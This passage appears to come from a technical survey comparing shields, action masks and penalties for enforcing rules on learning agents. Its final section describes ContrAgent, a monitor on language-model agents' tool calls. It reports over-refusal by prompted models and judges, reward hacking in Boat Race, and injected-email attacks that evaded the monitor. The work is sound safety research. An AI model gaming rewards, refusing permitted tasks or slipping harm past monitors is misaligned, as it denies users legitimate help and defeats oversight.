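Stricter limits led to fewer violations. A simplified example shows why a small tolerance changes the route so much. Suppose the wind has a 5 percent chance of pushing the drone towards a wall at each step. Right beside the wall, one push causes a crash, so the risk is at least 5 percent. One cell farther out, a crash takes two pushes in a row, which has a probability of 0.05² = 0.25 percent. A limit of 3 percent rules out the cells beside the wall but allows the next ones. A limit of 0 rules out both, which may close the passage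 between the buildings.

The drone takes a detour mostly because its rule is stricter, not because of a fault in the shield. If it may never take any risk, it has to fly around the building, however it learns.

The comparison with the unshielded agent is harder to interpret, because its reward included penalties for crashes. The unshielded drone flew the shortest path, so it probably earned more reward on its successful flights than the shielded drones did. The experiment shows that moderate shields gave the best balance of speed and crashes at the penalty the designers chose, but not that they gave the highest task return.

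### Why a shield can speed up learning or slow it down

A shield speeds up learning mainly by preventing episodes that end early and teach the agent nothing about the task. Suppose a goal is 20 steps away and one of the four actions at each step is fatal. An agent that moves at random survives all 20 steps with probability 0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.3 percent. With a shield, it always survives, so every episode gives it a chance to find the goal. Könighofer and colleagues expect the largest gains where rewards are rare.

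The gain is also large if avoiding danger is the hardest part of the task. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents to reach a goal on a grid patrolled by an opponent. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal, and lost 1 for being caught and 0.01 for each step. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent and its reward stayed low. In a similar experiment with an adversarial drone, the unshielded agent eventually caught up, so the shield only saved training time.

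Könighofer and colleagues give several reasons why a shield can also slow learning. It overwrites some of the agent's actions, and a strict shield may keep the agent out of the part of the environment where it would find the best policy. An agent that never enters an unsafe state may also generalize less well, because it has no examples of what goes wrong there.

An over-cautious model can lower task performance further, even after training. Pranger and Könighofer's opponent followed a fixed patrol route, but their shield was built for an opponent that could make any move to catch the agent, so it forbade some moves that were safe against the real patrol. The agent still learned well, presumably because the grid left it enough other ways to the goal.

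Too little data has the same effect on the robust shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. With few samples, the agents followed the rule far more often than required and earned less reward than they could have.

### Masking and penalizing compared directly

The clearest comparison of blocking actions with penalizing them comes from a setting without danger. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) trained agents on a small strategy game in which a worker harvests resources and carries them to a base. Most actions in this game are invalid, for example because they give an order to an empty cell, and an invalid action only wastes the agent's time.

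Larger maps have more invalid actions. The agent usually has two units to command, so a randomly chosen cell contains one of them with probability 2/16 = 12.5 percent on a 4-by-4 map and 2/576 ≈ 0.35 percent on a 24-by-24 map.

Huang and Ontañón trained one group of agents with action masking and others with a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid action. All agents trained with PPO for 500,000 steps, and the results are averages over four runs. A score of 40 counts as solving the task.

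| Map | Masking | Best of the four penalties | Trained with the mask, tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 by 10 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 by 16 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 by 24 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

Penalties worked only on the smallest map, and performance there depended on the size of the penalty. Agents solved the task with a penalty of 0.01, scored 30 with a penalty of 0.1, and scored 0 with a penalty of 1. On the larger maps, most penalized agents learned to stop choosing invalid units but did almost nothing useful, so counting only violations would have made them look successful.

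The masked agents solved every map after 9 to 18 percent of the training steps. An incomplete version of masking, in which the agent sampled from the masked probabilities but computed its updates from the unmasked ones, was less reliable. It needed 49 percent of the steps on the largest map, and the agent's policy changed much more abruptly between updates.

Masking invalid actions doesn't lower the achievable return, because those actions never help the agent. Blocking a forbidden action lowers the return if that action would have been the best one available. Huang and Ontañón's experiment masks invalid actions, so it measures the performance lost to the enforcement method alone.

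### Why penalties can suppress useful actions

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the failure. A neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so when the agent tries an invalid action, training lowers that action's probability both in that state and in states the network represents similarly.

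Their example is an agent in a corridor with a staircase at the end. The action "descend" is useful only at the staircase, so every update while the agent explores the corridor makes "descend" less likely. By the time the agent reaches the staircase, it has almost stopped trying the action it needs.

Zabounidis and colleagues prove an upper limit for this probability. With n actions that start out equally likely,

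probability of the action at its first useful state ≤ e^(−K) / n

where K is the sum of the small reductions from all updates so far. With 10 actions and a reduction of 0.01 per update, K is 5 after 500 updates. The probability is then at most 0.07 percent, or one attempt in about 1,500. A reward for randomness keeps the probability from falling to zero, but it also makes learning less efficient.

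The proof covers policies that are linear in a shared set of features, and it assumes that a valid action is better than the invalid one in every state visited so far. Deep networks do not meet the first condition exactly, but measurements showed that their internal features for different states overlap enough to cause the same suppression.

A similar problem could arise in the water tank, where opening the valve is forbidden above 93 liters and necessary below 2. A penalized agent that spends its early training with a nearly full tank learns to avoid "open", and may still avoid it when the tank is about to run dry. A masked agent does not have this problem, because the mask removes the forbidden action from the update.

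With masking, as with a shield without penalties, the network never learns which actions are invalid, so its performance drops once the mask is removed, as the last column of the table above shows. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore add an output that predicts which actions are valid, train it alongside the policy, and use its predictions in place of the mask at test time. Agents scored 43.2 with predicted masks and 43.9 with correct ones, a loss of 2 percent. However, a wrong prediction allows a safety violation, so a predicted mask cannot replace a shield when safety must be guaranteed.

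### A penalty that prevents the agent from reaching its goal

Ascari and colleagues repeat the comparison with real safety rules in a simulated city. On the larger map, the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, discounted by the number of steps, and a violation ends the episode. The safe route takes a long detour around a military zone. All the agents in the next table choose among the same four options. Some receive a fixed penalty for every violation, and others train with a Lagrangian method, which adjusts the penalty to meet a limit.

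| Training | Return | Violations in training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty, six sizes from 0.1 to 1 | 0.000 for every size | 139 to 147 |
| Lagrangian, limit 0, fast adjustment | 0.000 | 206 |
| Lagrangian, limit 0, slower adjustment | 0.405 | 638 |
| Lagrangian, limit 0.05, slower adjustment | 0.602 | 773 |

The same agent with neither a penalty nor a shield consistently learned to reach the goal. Even a penalty of 0.1, a tenth of the undiscounted goal reward, stopped it from doing so, probably because the agent incurs penalties long before it first reaches the goal and learns to avoid moving through the city at all.

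Every Lagrangian setting that solved the task in all runs caused more than 750 violations. The 0.405 in the table is an average over three runs and equals two thirds of the return of a successful run, which suggests that two runs solved the task and one earned nothing. A builder who sees only the average might conclude that this setting produces a mediocre but usable agent.

The agent with the option shield reached the goal consistently. When the shield learned its safety estimates during training, the agent committed 87 percent fewer violations than an unshielded agent with the same options. Agents that chose one move at a time never learned to reach the goal, with or without a shield, because it was about 100 steps away and they explored too slowly to find it. The shield that checked single moves still prevented most violations.

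### What penalties cost in Pac-Man

Penalties worked much better in a 2026 study by Neufeld and colleagues, who combined deep learning with the version of the restraining bolt that penalizes violations. The agent plays Pac-Man in a maze of 5 by 18 cells with 55 food pellets and two ghosts that move at random. It earns 10 points for each pellet and 500 for eating them all. It loses 1 point for each step and 500 if a ghost catches it, which ends the game. Two special pellets let Pac-Man eat ghosts for a short time, for 200 points per ghost.

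The study used these rules in several combinations:

- **Vegan:** Pac-Man must not eat ghosts.
- **Vegetarian:** Pac-Man may eat the blue ghost but not the orange one.
- **Hungry:** Pac-Man must eat a ghost before the score reaches 100.

The combination of "hungry" and "vegan" is deliberately contradictory, and "hungry" has priority. The agent observes 83 features of the game and the states of the rules' automata. For each combination, Neufeld and colleagues trained 20 policies with deep Q-learning (DQN) and 20 with PPO, and tested each policy in 10,000 games.

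The game's scoring lets us separate the points lost because of the rule from those lost because of the method. The highest possible score is 1,795, which is 550 for the pellets, 500 for winning and 800 for eating each ghost twice, minus one point for each of 55 steps. Without eating ghosts, an agent can score at most 995. The upper limits in the table are calculated the same way.

| Rules | Upper limit | DQN score | PPO score | Violations per game, DQN and PPO |
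|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,795 | 1,490 | 1,498 | – |
| Vegan | 995 | 869 | 839 | 0.009 and 0.005 |
| Vegetarian | 1,395 | 1,214 | 963 | 0.053 and 0.024 |
| Hungry | 1,795 | 1,438 | 1,441 | 0.12 and 0.06 |
| Hungry and vegan | 1,195 | 44 | 909 | "Hungry": 0.41 and 0.04 |

The vegan rule lowered the DQN agent's score by 621 points, almost entirely because of the rule itself. With the rule, the agent reached 87 percent of its upper limit, compared with 83 percent without rules, and won 93 percent of its games, compared with 84 percent. Without rules, the agents ate about 3.7 ghosts per game.

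Under the vegetarian rule, the PPO agent ate the permitted blue ghost only 0.73 times per game, compared with 1.82 times without rules. The uneaten ghosts account for about 217 points, most of the gap between its score and the DQN agent's. Neufeld and colleagues think PPO had trouble using the features it received to tell the ghosts apart, so the penalty for eating the orange ghost also discouraged eating the blue one. An over-cautious shield has a similar effect when it blocks safe actions.

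With the contradictory rules, the choice of algorithm made the largest difference. PPO won 82 percent of its games, while DQN won 18 percent. PPO also ate 1.03 ghosts per game, close to the single ghost the rules call for. The designers had tuned the penalties for PPO, which may explain some of DQN's failure. Penalties that work with one learning algorithm may not work with another.

Neufeld and colleagues also trained DQN agents on screen images. These agents learned the vegan, vegetarian and hungry rules, but won only 65 percent of their games under the hungry rule. Training failed on the contradictory rules because the penalty for not eating a ghost arrives only when the score reaches 100, and the agent could not connect it to its earlier choices.

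### The search for penalties

The penalty algorithm described earlier is too expensive for a game of this size, so the designers searched for good values instead. For each combination of rules, they tried 100 sets of penalties between 50 and 5,000. They trained five policies with each set, tested every policy in 1,000 games, and gave the set a grade:

grade = score / highest possible score + sum over rules of b^rank × (share of possible violations avoided)

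A more important rule has a higher rank, and b sets how much more it counts. The designers used b = 10.

Training one policy for 20 million steps took about five hours on one processor core. A penalty search with 100 sets and five policies per set takes about 2,500 core-hours for a rule that needs this much training. Plots of return don't show this computation, but a builder has to do it to choose a penalty, and may have to repeat it when the rules or the game change.

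The search selected a penalty of 1,637 for the vegan rule, about eight times the 200 points a ghost is worth. In theory, a penalty slightly above 200 should be enough to make eating a ghost unprofitable. A larger one presumably helps because the agent's estimates are inexact and it sometimes runs into ghosts by accident. As the penalty grew, violations and scores both fell and then leveled off, so the exact value mattered little beyond that point. The value mattered more with the contradictory rules, because too large a penalty for eating ghosts increased violations of the "hungry" rule.

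The penalized agents compare well with two earlier methods, policy fixes and OFTEN-DeepRL, which use a planner and an abstract model of the game to correct the agent's decisions. On the vegan rule, the penalized PPO agent scored 839 with 0.005 violations per game. OFTEN-DeepRL scored 825 with 0.06, and policy fixes scored 793 with 0.19. On the vegetarian rule, the DQN agent scored 1,214 and OFTEN-DeepRL scored 1,139, but DQN had slightly more violations per game (0.053 against 0.03). The penalized agents trained for more steps, while the other methods took longer per step because of planning.

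### When strict priority stops the agent from working

The earlier work on computing penalties ranked the rules strictly and put the task last. Neufeld and colleagues argue that this can make an agent give up its task. They give the example of a self-driving car whose most important rule is to avoid collisions. Any trip carries some risk of a collision, and under a strict ranking even a tiny risk outweighs the whole value of the trip, so the car stays in the garage, where there is no risk.

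A finite penalty avoids this. If a trip is worth 10 and the risk of a collision is one in a million, the car drives as long as the penalty for a collision is below 10 million. The value of b in the grade controls the same trade-off. A very large b approaches a strict ranking, while a small b lets a big improvement elsewhere outweigh slightly more violations of the top rule.

The garage is a thought experiment, and the measured problem is milder. For a combination of the hungry and vegetarian rules, Neufeld and colleagues calculated which penalties the search would have selected at different values of b. Raising b reduced violations of the top rule only marginally and made violations of the lower one much more frequent. The agent did not abandon its task, and its score rose slightly because it ate more forbidden ghosts.

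A shield with a risk limit of zero can have the same effect as a strict ranking. The drone in the wind had a safe detour, but if the wind could have blown it into a wall on every route, a limit of zero would have left it no way to deliver the package.

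## Choosing a method and combining the two

Many failures of shields and penalties happen because the method does not suit the rule or the system. Six questions can reveal this mismatch before anyone builds anything. Those that can rule out a method come first, followed by those that mainly affect the resources it requires.

### Six tests

1. **Does the rule forbid something, or must something eventually happen?** A shield needs a last moment at which it can still step in, and an open-ended goal has none. Many requirements mix the two. The designer should then split them, leave the goal to the reward, and apply the remaining tests to the prohibition. A goal with a deadline counts as a prohibition.

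2. **Can the agent always obey?** If every action breaks one rule or another, a shield has nothing to allow. For a small model, solving the safety game answers the question, because an empty winning region means that no controller can keep the rule. Penalties still work when rules conflict, since the designer can rank them. They also suit duties that arise only after a violation. The merchant of Neufeld and colleagues must stay out of dangerous areas, but if it enters one and bandits attack, it must give up its goods. The safety automaton for the first duty never leaves its error state after that, so a shield would need a separate rule for the second.

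3. **Is there a model that the designer trusts?** Without one, a shield cannot look ahead. Looking ahead is unnecessary, though, when a single recognizable action is itself the violation, such as handing wine to a child. Blocking that action is enough. If the model is sound but its probabilities are uncertain, a probabilistic shield may still be possible.

4. **Is a single violation in training tolerable?** Penalties cannot prevent the first violation, so they are unacceptable on their own if the agent must learn on a real system where a violation would be serious. A designer who also has no trustworthy model or safe backup controller should not train on that system.

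5. **Can the designer retrain the agent, and will a monitor stay in place?** Rewards work only through training, so they cannot restrain a controller that the designer bought and cannot change. A shield protects only while it runs. If the agent is fixed and no monitor can run, the designer can only check the finished policy and decide whether to use it.

6. **Will the rule change?** A designer can replace a shield without touching the policy, whereas a rule learned through penalties is part of the policy.

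### The tank, the party robot and Pac-Man

| Test | Hot-water tank | Party robot | Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition or goal? | Prohibition | Both | "Vegan" is a prohibition, "hungry" a goal with a deadline |
| Always possible to obey? | Yes, from a suitable starting state | Yes for the prohibitions, since the robot can decline to serve | "Hungry" and "vegan" conflict |
| Trusted model? | Yes, the limits on the flows | Not needed | Yes, the game's own rules |
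| Violations in training tolerable? | Not on a real tank | Only in a simulator | Yes |
| Retraining and a monitor? | Both possible | Both possible | Both possible |
| Will the rule change? | Rarely | Rarely | Often, if designers try out rules |
| Choice | Shield | Block forbidden servings, reward the rest | Ranked penalties, or a shield for "vegan" alone |

A shield suits the tank by every criterion, but the party robot needs both methods. A shield can enforce "no alcohol for minors" and "no second helpings" because both rules restrict only serving, which the robot can always refrain from. The robot also needs a reward for giving every guest a drink and a snack, as the specification requires, because a robot that never serves anyone breaks no prohibition.

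In Pac-Man, enforcing a set of rules can be a mistake even when the agent can obey them all. "Hungry" sets its deadline at a score of 100, so Pac-Man can obey both rules by eating no ghost and never reaching that score. A shield enforcing both would therefore block any pellet that brought the score to 100, putting most of the game's points out of reach. Ranked penalties avoid this by giving "hungry" priority.

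A designer who wanted a shield could rewrite the pair as "eat one ghost before the score reaches 100, and none after that", but this would work only if Pac-Man could always avoid the second ghost while it was still edible.

### Masks written as formulas about the past

The method used for the party robot is called a preemptive restraining bolt. *Preemptive Restraining Bolts*, by Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, proposed it in 2023, and *Pure-Past Action Masking*, by the same group, developed the theory further in 2024. The group includes Giuseppe De Giacomo, an author of the original restraining bolt. Like the original, the preemptive bolt separates what the agent observes from what the rule mentions, but it works like a preemptive shield, removing actions and adding no reward.

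A pure-past mask consists of a set of facts and one formula φₐ for each action a. The agent may take action a only if φₐ is true of the history so far. The formulas use a version of temporal logic that looks backwards:

- Y p means that p held one step ago.
- p S q means that q held at some point and p has held ever since.
- O p means that p has held at least once.

For the party robot, only "serve" needs a formula. The mask allows it if, for some guest g,

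```
at(g) ∧ [ (holding food ∧ ¬O served-food(g))
        ∨ (holding drink ∧ ¬O served-drink(g)
           ∧ (¬minor(g) ∨ ¬holding alcohol)) ]
```

The robot must be at a guest's place with something the guest has not yet had, and it must not offer alcohol to a minor.

The mask can be computed at each step without going back over the history. O p is true now if p is true now or if O p was true one step ago, and the other operators have similar update rules, so it is enough to store one true-or-false value for each part of each formula. Varricchione and colleagues add these values to the agent's state, which makes the process Markov again, and prove that ordinary learning on the larger state can find the best policy that obeys the mask. The number of states grows at most exponentially with the length of the formulas, compared with a double exponential worst case for a shield's safety automaton.

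They tested the mask against the original bolt on a 5-by-5 grid with four guests. Both agents trained for 4,000 iterations in each of ten runs, with 20 percent random moves. The agent with the bolt broke the rule a median of 164.5 times. The masked agent could not break it. It also learned to complete all the serving tasks sooner, probably because it had fewer useless actions to try, as in Huang and Ontañón's strategy game.

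The second experiment used a mask to repair a badly designed reward. In Boat Race, an agent should sail clockwise around a track with four checkpoints. It loses 1 per step and earns 3 whenever it reaches a checkpoint from the correct side, so it can collect rewards by moving back and forth over one checkpoint. An unmasked Q-learning agent did this and made as many counterclockwise moves as clockwise ones. The mask allows "west" only if the last checkpoint was the southern or eastern one:

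¬(north ∨ west) S (south ∨ east)

With similar formulas for the other directions, the agent learned to complete laps.

### Why masks can do whatever shields can

Varricchione and colleagues prove that for every preemptive shield there is a pure-past mask that allows exactly the same actions.

1. What a shield allows depends on the state m of the abstraction, the state q of the rule's automaton, and the current label ℓ. There are finitely many combinations.
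2. The proof assumes that the mask can read m and ℓ directly as facts.
3. The mask can work out q from the history. An automaton translated from a temporal-logic formula cannot count in cycles, for example by tracking whether the number of steps so far is even. For such automata, an older result provides a past formula P_q that is true of exactly the histories that lead to q.
4. For each action a, the designer lists every combination in which the shield allows a and joins them with "or":

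φₐ = OR over all such combinations of (m ∧ ℓ ∧ P_q)

In the bomb rule, for instance, the automaton is in state 2 when the robot is on a bomb and was on one a step earlier, written b ∧ Y b. If no two bombs are adjacent, a single formula is enough to enforce the rule, allowing the robot to stand still only when ¬(b ∧ Y b) holds.

Step 4 starts from a finished shield, so the theorem shows that the right formulas exist but gives no way to find them without solving the game. Varricchione and colleagues acknowledge that the designer of a mask must specify directly when each action is safe, whereas the designer of a shield describes the behaviour of the whole system and the algorithm derives those conditions.

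The tank shows how easily a designer can get this wrong. The preemptive-bolt paper worked out by hand the limits of 93 liters for opening the valve and 4 for closing it. Both papers then give these formulas, in which "open" and "close" on the right stand for the valve's latest setting:

```
allow open:   level ≤ 93 ∧ (close → Y close ∧ YY close)
allow close:  level ≥ 4  ∧ (open → Y open ∧ YY open)
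```

If the agent opens the valve at 92.5 liters, the level may be 94.5 a second later. The mask would then forbid "open", because the level is above 93, and "close", because the valve has been open for only one second, leaving the agent with no action.

The safety game avoids this dead end by producing a separate limit for each valve state, so the 93-liter limit applies only to opening a closed valve and the 4-liter limit only to closing an open one. Varricchione and colleagues assume that at least one action is always available, so their learning theorem does not cover the formulas as written.

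A mask is therefore a good choice when each prohibition concerns one recognizable action, or when nobody has a model. Varricchione and colleagues recommend it for much the same cases. If the danger builds over several steps, as in the tank, the designer should solve the game and copy the resulting limits into the formulas.

### Running the shield only where the policy needs it

Another way to combine the two is to train the agent with rewards to follow the rule as well as it can, then use a verification program to find the situations in which it might still break the rule, and run the shield only there. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) developed this method in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* because their shield, which checked every action, was slow. On Particle World, a simple navigation task, it made each episode 31 to 40 times slower but overrode only 5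 to 11 percent of the agent's actions.

The team could not drop the shield altogether. It had trained more than 250 policies and picked the five best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but a verification program found inputs on which each could collide. This is unsurprising because 100 trials without a collision rule out only collision rates above about 3 percent.

The method has five steps.

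1. A fast program, ε-ProVe, splits the space of possible inputs into regions and tests samples from each. It classes a region as safe if it finds no input that leads to an unsafe action.
2. A slower program, Marabou, tries to prove that the policy acts safely on every input in each region classed as safe. If it finds a counterexample, the region becomes unsafe.
3. A clustering algorithm merges the unsafe regions, about 60,000 on average in Particle World, into fewer and larger ones. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, which costs time but not safety.
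4. A solver can compress the description of these regions into a short formula. The experiments left this step out because it made the system slightly slower.
5. At each decision, the system checks whether the current input lies in an unsafe region, and calls the shield only if it does.

| Measure | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions that used the shield | 29–45% | 1–3% for three policies, 53–62% for two |
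| Slowdown with the shield always on | 31–40 times | 4.4–4.8 times |
| Slowdown with verification-guided shielding | 13–22 times | 1.5–3.6 times |

In the second task, the agent steers a simulated robot using its local sensors. The results are better on this task, but Corsi and colleagues skipped step 2 to save time, so the guarantee is only probabilistic. On Particle World, the proofs took 1.5 to 2.25 hours per policy.

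Unlike an ordinary shield, however, this method requires access to the policy's network, and any further training invalidates the map of safe regions. Marabou also supports only some types of network.

When a rule depends on history, step 2 must also prove that the policy's action is on the shield's list of safe actions, because an action that avoids a crash at the next step may still send the car over the cliff later. And the automaton must keep reading labels and actions while the shield is off, or the shield will start from the wrong state.

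### When the rule changes

Recomputing the tank's shield takes less than a second, so it is practical to do so whenever a rule is added. Recomputing is a problem for a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves, because each obstacle changes the rule. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) have the designer list every basic rule that might apply, such as "never enter cell 17", and compute one shield for each in advance. At run time, the system combines the shields for the rules currently in force.

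Combining shields means allowing only the actions that every shield allows, and then removing dead ends. Suppose a robot that cannot stop or reverse is about to enter a corridor with a door on each side at the end. One rule forbids the left room and the other the right room. Each shield allows the robot to enter the corridor, because its own rule leaves one door available. But the two shields have no action in common at the doors, so the combined shield must keep the robot out of the corridor. The algorithm finds dead ends with the same shrinking calculation that produced the original shields, but it has fewer actions to consider. Corsi and colleagues prove that the result is the most permissive shield for the combined rule.

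In the experiments, the robot saw a square area divided into at least 400 cells, any of which could contain an obstacle. Computing a shield for every combination of obstacles would take at least 2⁴⁰⁰ calculations. Preparing the individual shields took 3 to 19 minutes in total, depending on the grid's resolution. Adapting them took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, which was up to five times faster than computing a new shield from scratch. This is still slow for the simulated robot, which made a decision every 0.1 seconds.

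A new rule can also take effect when the system is in a state from which no strategy can guarantee compliance. Suppose the tank's valve has been open for one second at 94 liters when the minimum holding time rises from three seconds to five. The valve would have to stay open for four more seconds, and the level could reach 102 liters. The old shield has to remain in force until the system reaches the winning region of the new rule.

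Corsi and colleagues use this kind of handover. Each shield treats everything outside the robot's view as an obstacle, so it can keep the robot safe forever within the area the robot has already seen. If the shield for the new view offers no safe action, the robot continues with the old one. They prove that a safe action always exists if the robot starts with a working shield and the obstacles do not move. However, the robot sometimes got stuck and could not reach its target.

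Reward-based restraint can handle some changes too, if the agent keeps a separate violation estimate for each rule. It then picks the action with the highest value of

task estimate − sum over rules of rᵢ × fᵢ × (estimated violations of rule i)

where rᵢ is the penalty and fᵢ is 1 while rule i is in force and 0 while it is suspended. Neufeld and colleagues represent a permission, such as the merchant's permission to cut wood once, as a bonus that cancels the penalty.

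| Change | Dynamic shield | Separate violation estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend a rule | Leave its shield out of the combination | Set fᵢ to 0 |
| Restore a rule | Combine again and remove dead ends | Set fᵢ to 1, and perhaps recompute the penalties |
| Add an unforeseen rule | Compute one more shield from the model | Learn a new estimate and find a penalty |
| Guarantee after the change | No violation, once the system is in the new winning region | None |

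The estimates are easier to switch and need no model at run time, but they still reflect the old rules. The shield is better for handling rule changes when a violation matters. If a change only alters priorities among tasks, the estimates are often enough.

### Language-model agents that the deployer cannot retrain

A company that uses a language model to handle customer requests often rents the model from its developer. It can write instructions but cannot change how the model was trained, so it can enforce a rule strictly only with a monitor. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes such a monitor, ContrAgent. It checks tool calls, the structured commands a model uses to act on other software, for example to issue a refund.

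The designer writes each rule in temporal logic for finite runs. The rules use facts that software can check without a model: which tool the agent calls, with what arguments, how many times so far, and with whose permission. Each rule has two parts, an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the agent must keep while the assumption holds. ContrAgent turns both into automata. A language model may help draft the formulas, but people review them before use.

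Suppose the rule is "no refund before approval, and none above $42". The agent has approval and proposes a refund of $50. ContrAgent evaluates the call before the tool runs, finds that no continuation could repair the violation, and rejects it. The agent receives a short explanation, such as which tool it must call first, and can try again. The automaton does not record the rejected call, which avoids the bookkeeping error described earlier for post-posed shields. Depending on the rule, ContrAgent can also redirect a call to a safe alternative or pass it to a person.

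ContrAgent treats duties to act later differently. If a confirmation must follow a refund immediately, ContrAgent rejects every other action until the agent sends it. If the confirmation may come at any time, no single call breaks the rule, so ContrAgent reminds the agent of the open duty at the end of the session and records a failure if the agent still does not act.

Xiao and colleagues tested the system on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven areas such as banking and healthcare. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2025. "Success" is the share of permitted tasks it completed, and "safety" is the share of forbidden tasks it did not carry out.

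| Method | Success | Safety | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

Written instructions made the model refuse many requests that the procedure allowed, and the judging model was even more restrictive. ContrAgent's blocking decisions were almost as precise as the benchmark's own labels. With a weaker model, the safety rate for written instructions fell to 45 percent, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98 percent. ContrAgent's success rate fell to 68 percent, because blocking bad calls doesn't make the model better at the task.

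Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of that company's open-source software, so they have an interest in the product. The model is also old, and a stronger one might follow written instructions better.

Unlike a shield from a safety game, ContrAgent has no model of what the environment may do next. It rejects a call only if the call would violate the rule no matter what happened next. This is enough for rules that name the forbidden call, as with the party robot's "serve". It would not detect a danger that builds up over several harmless-looking calls unless the designer wrote a rule about the whole sequence.

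Missing rules are the larger weakness. In recorded runs of 23 models, the same set of rules caught about 75 percent of the unsafe runs, and Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses almost entirely to cases the rules did not cover. The rules also miss harm done in free text, without a tool call. In a separate test with malicious instructions hidden in emails and other data, 82 percent of the attacks that ContrAgent missed involved no malicious tool call.
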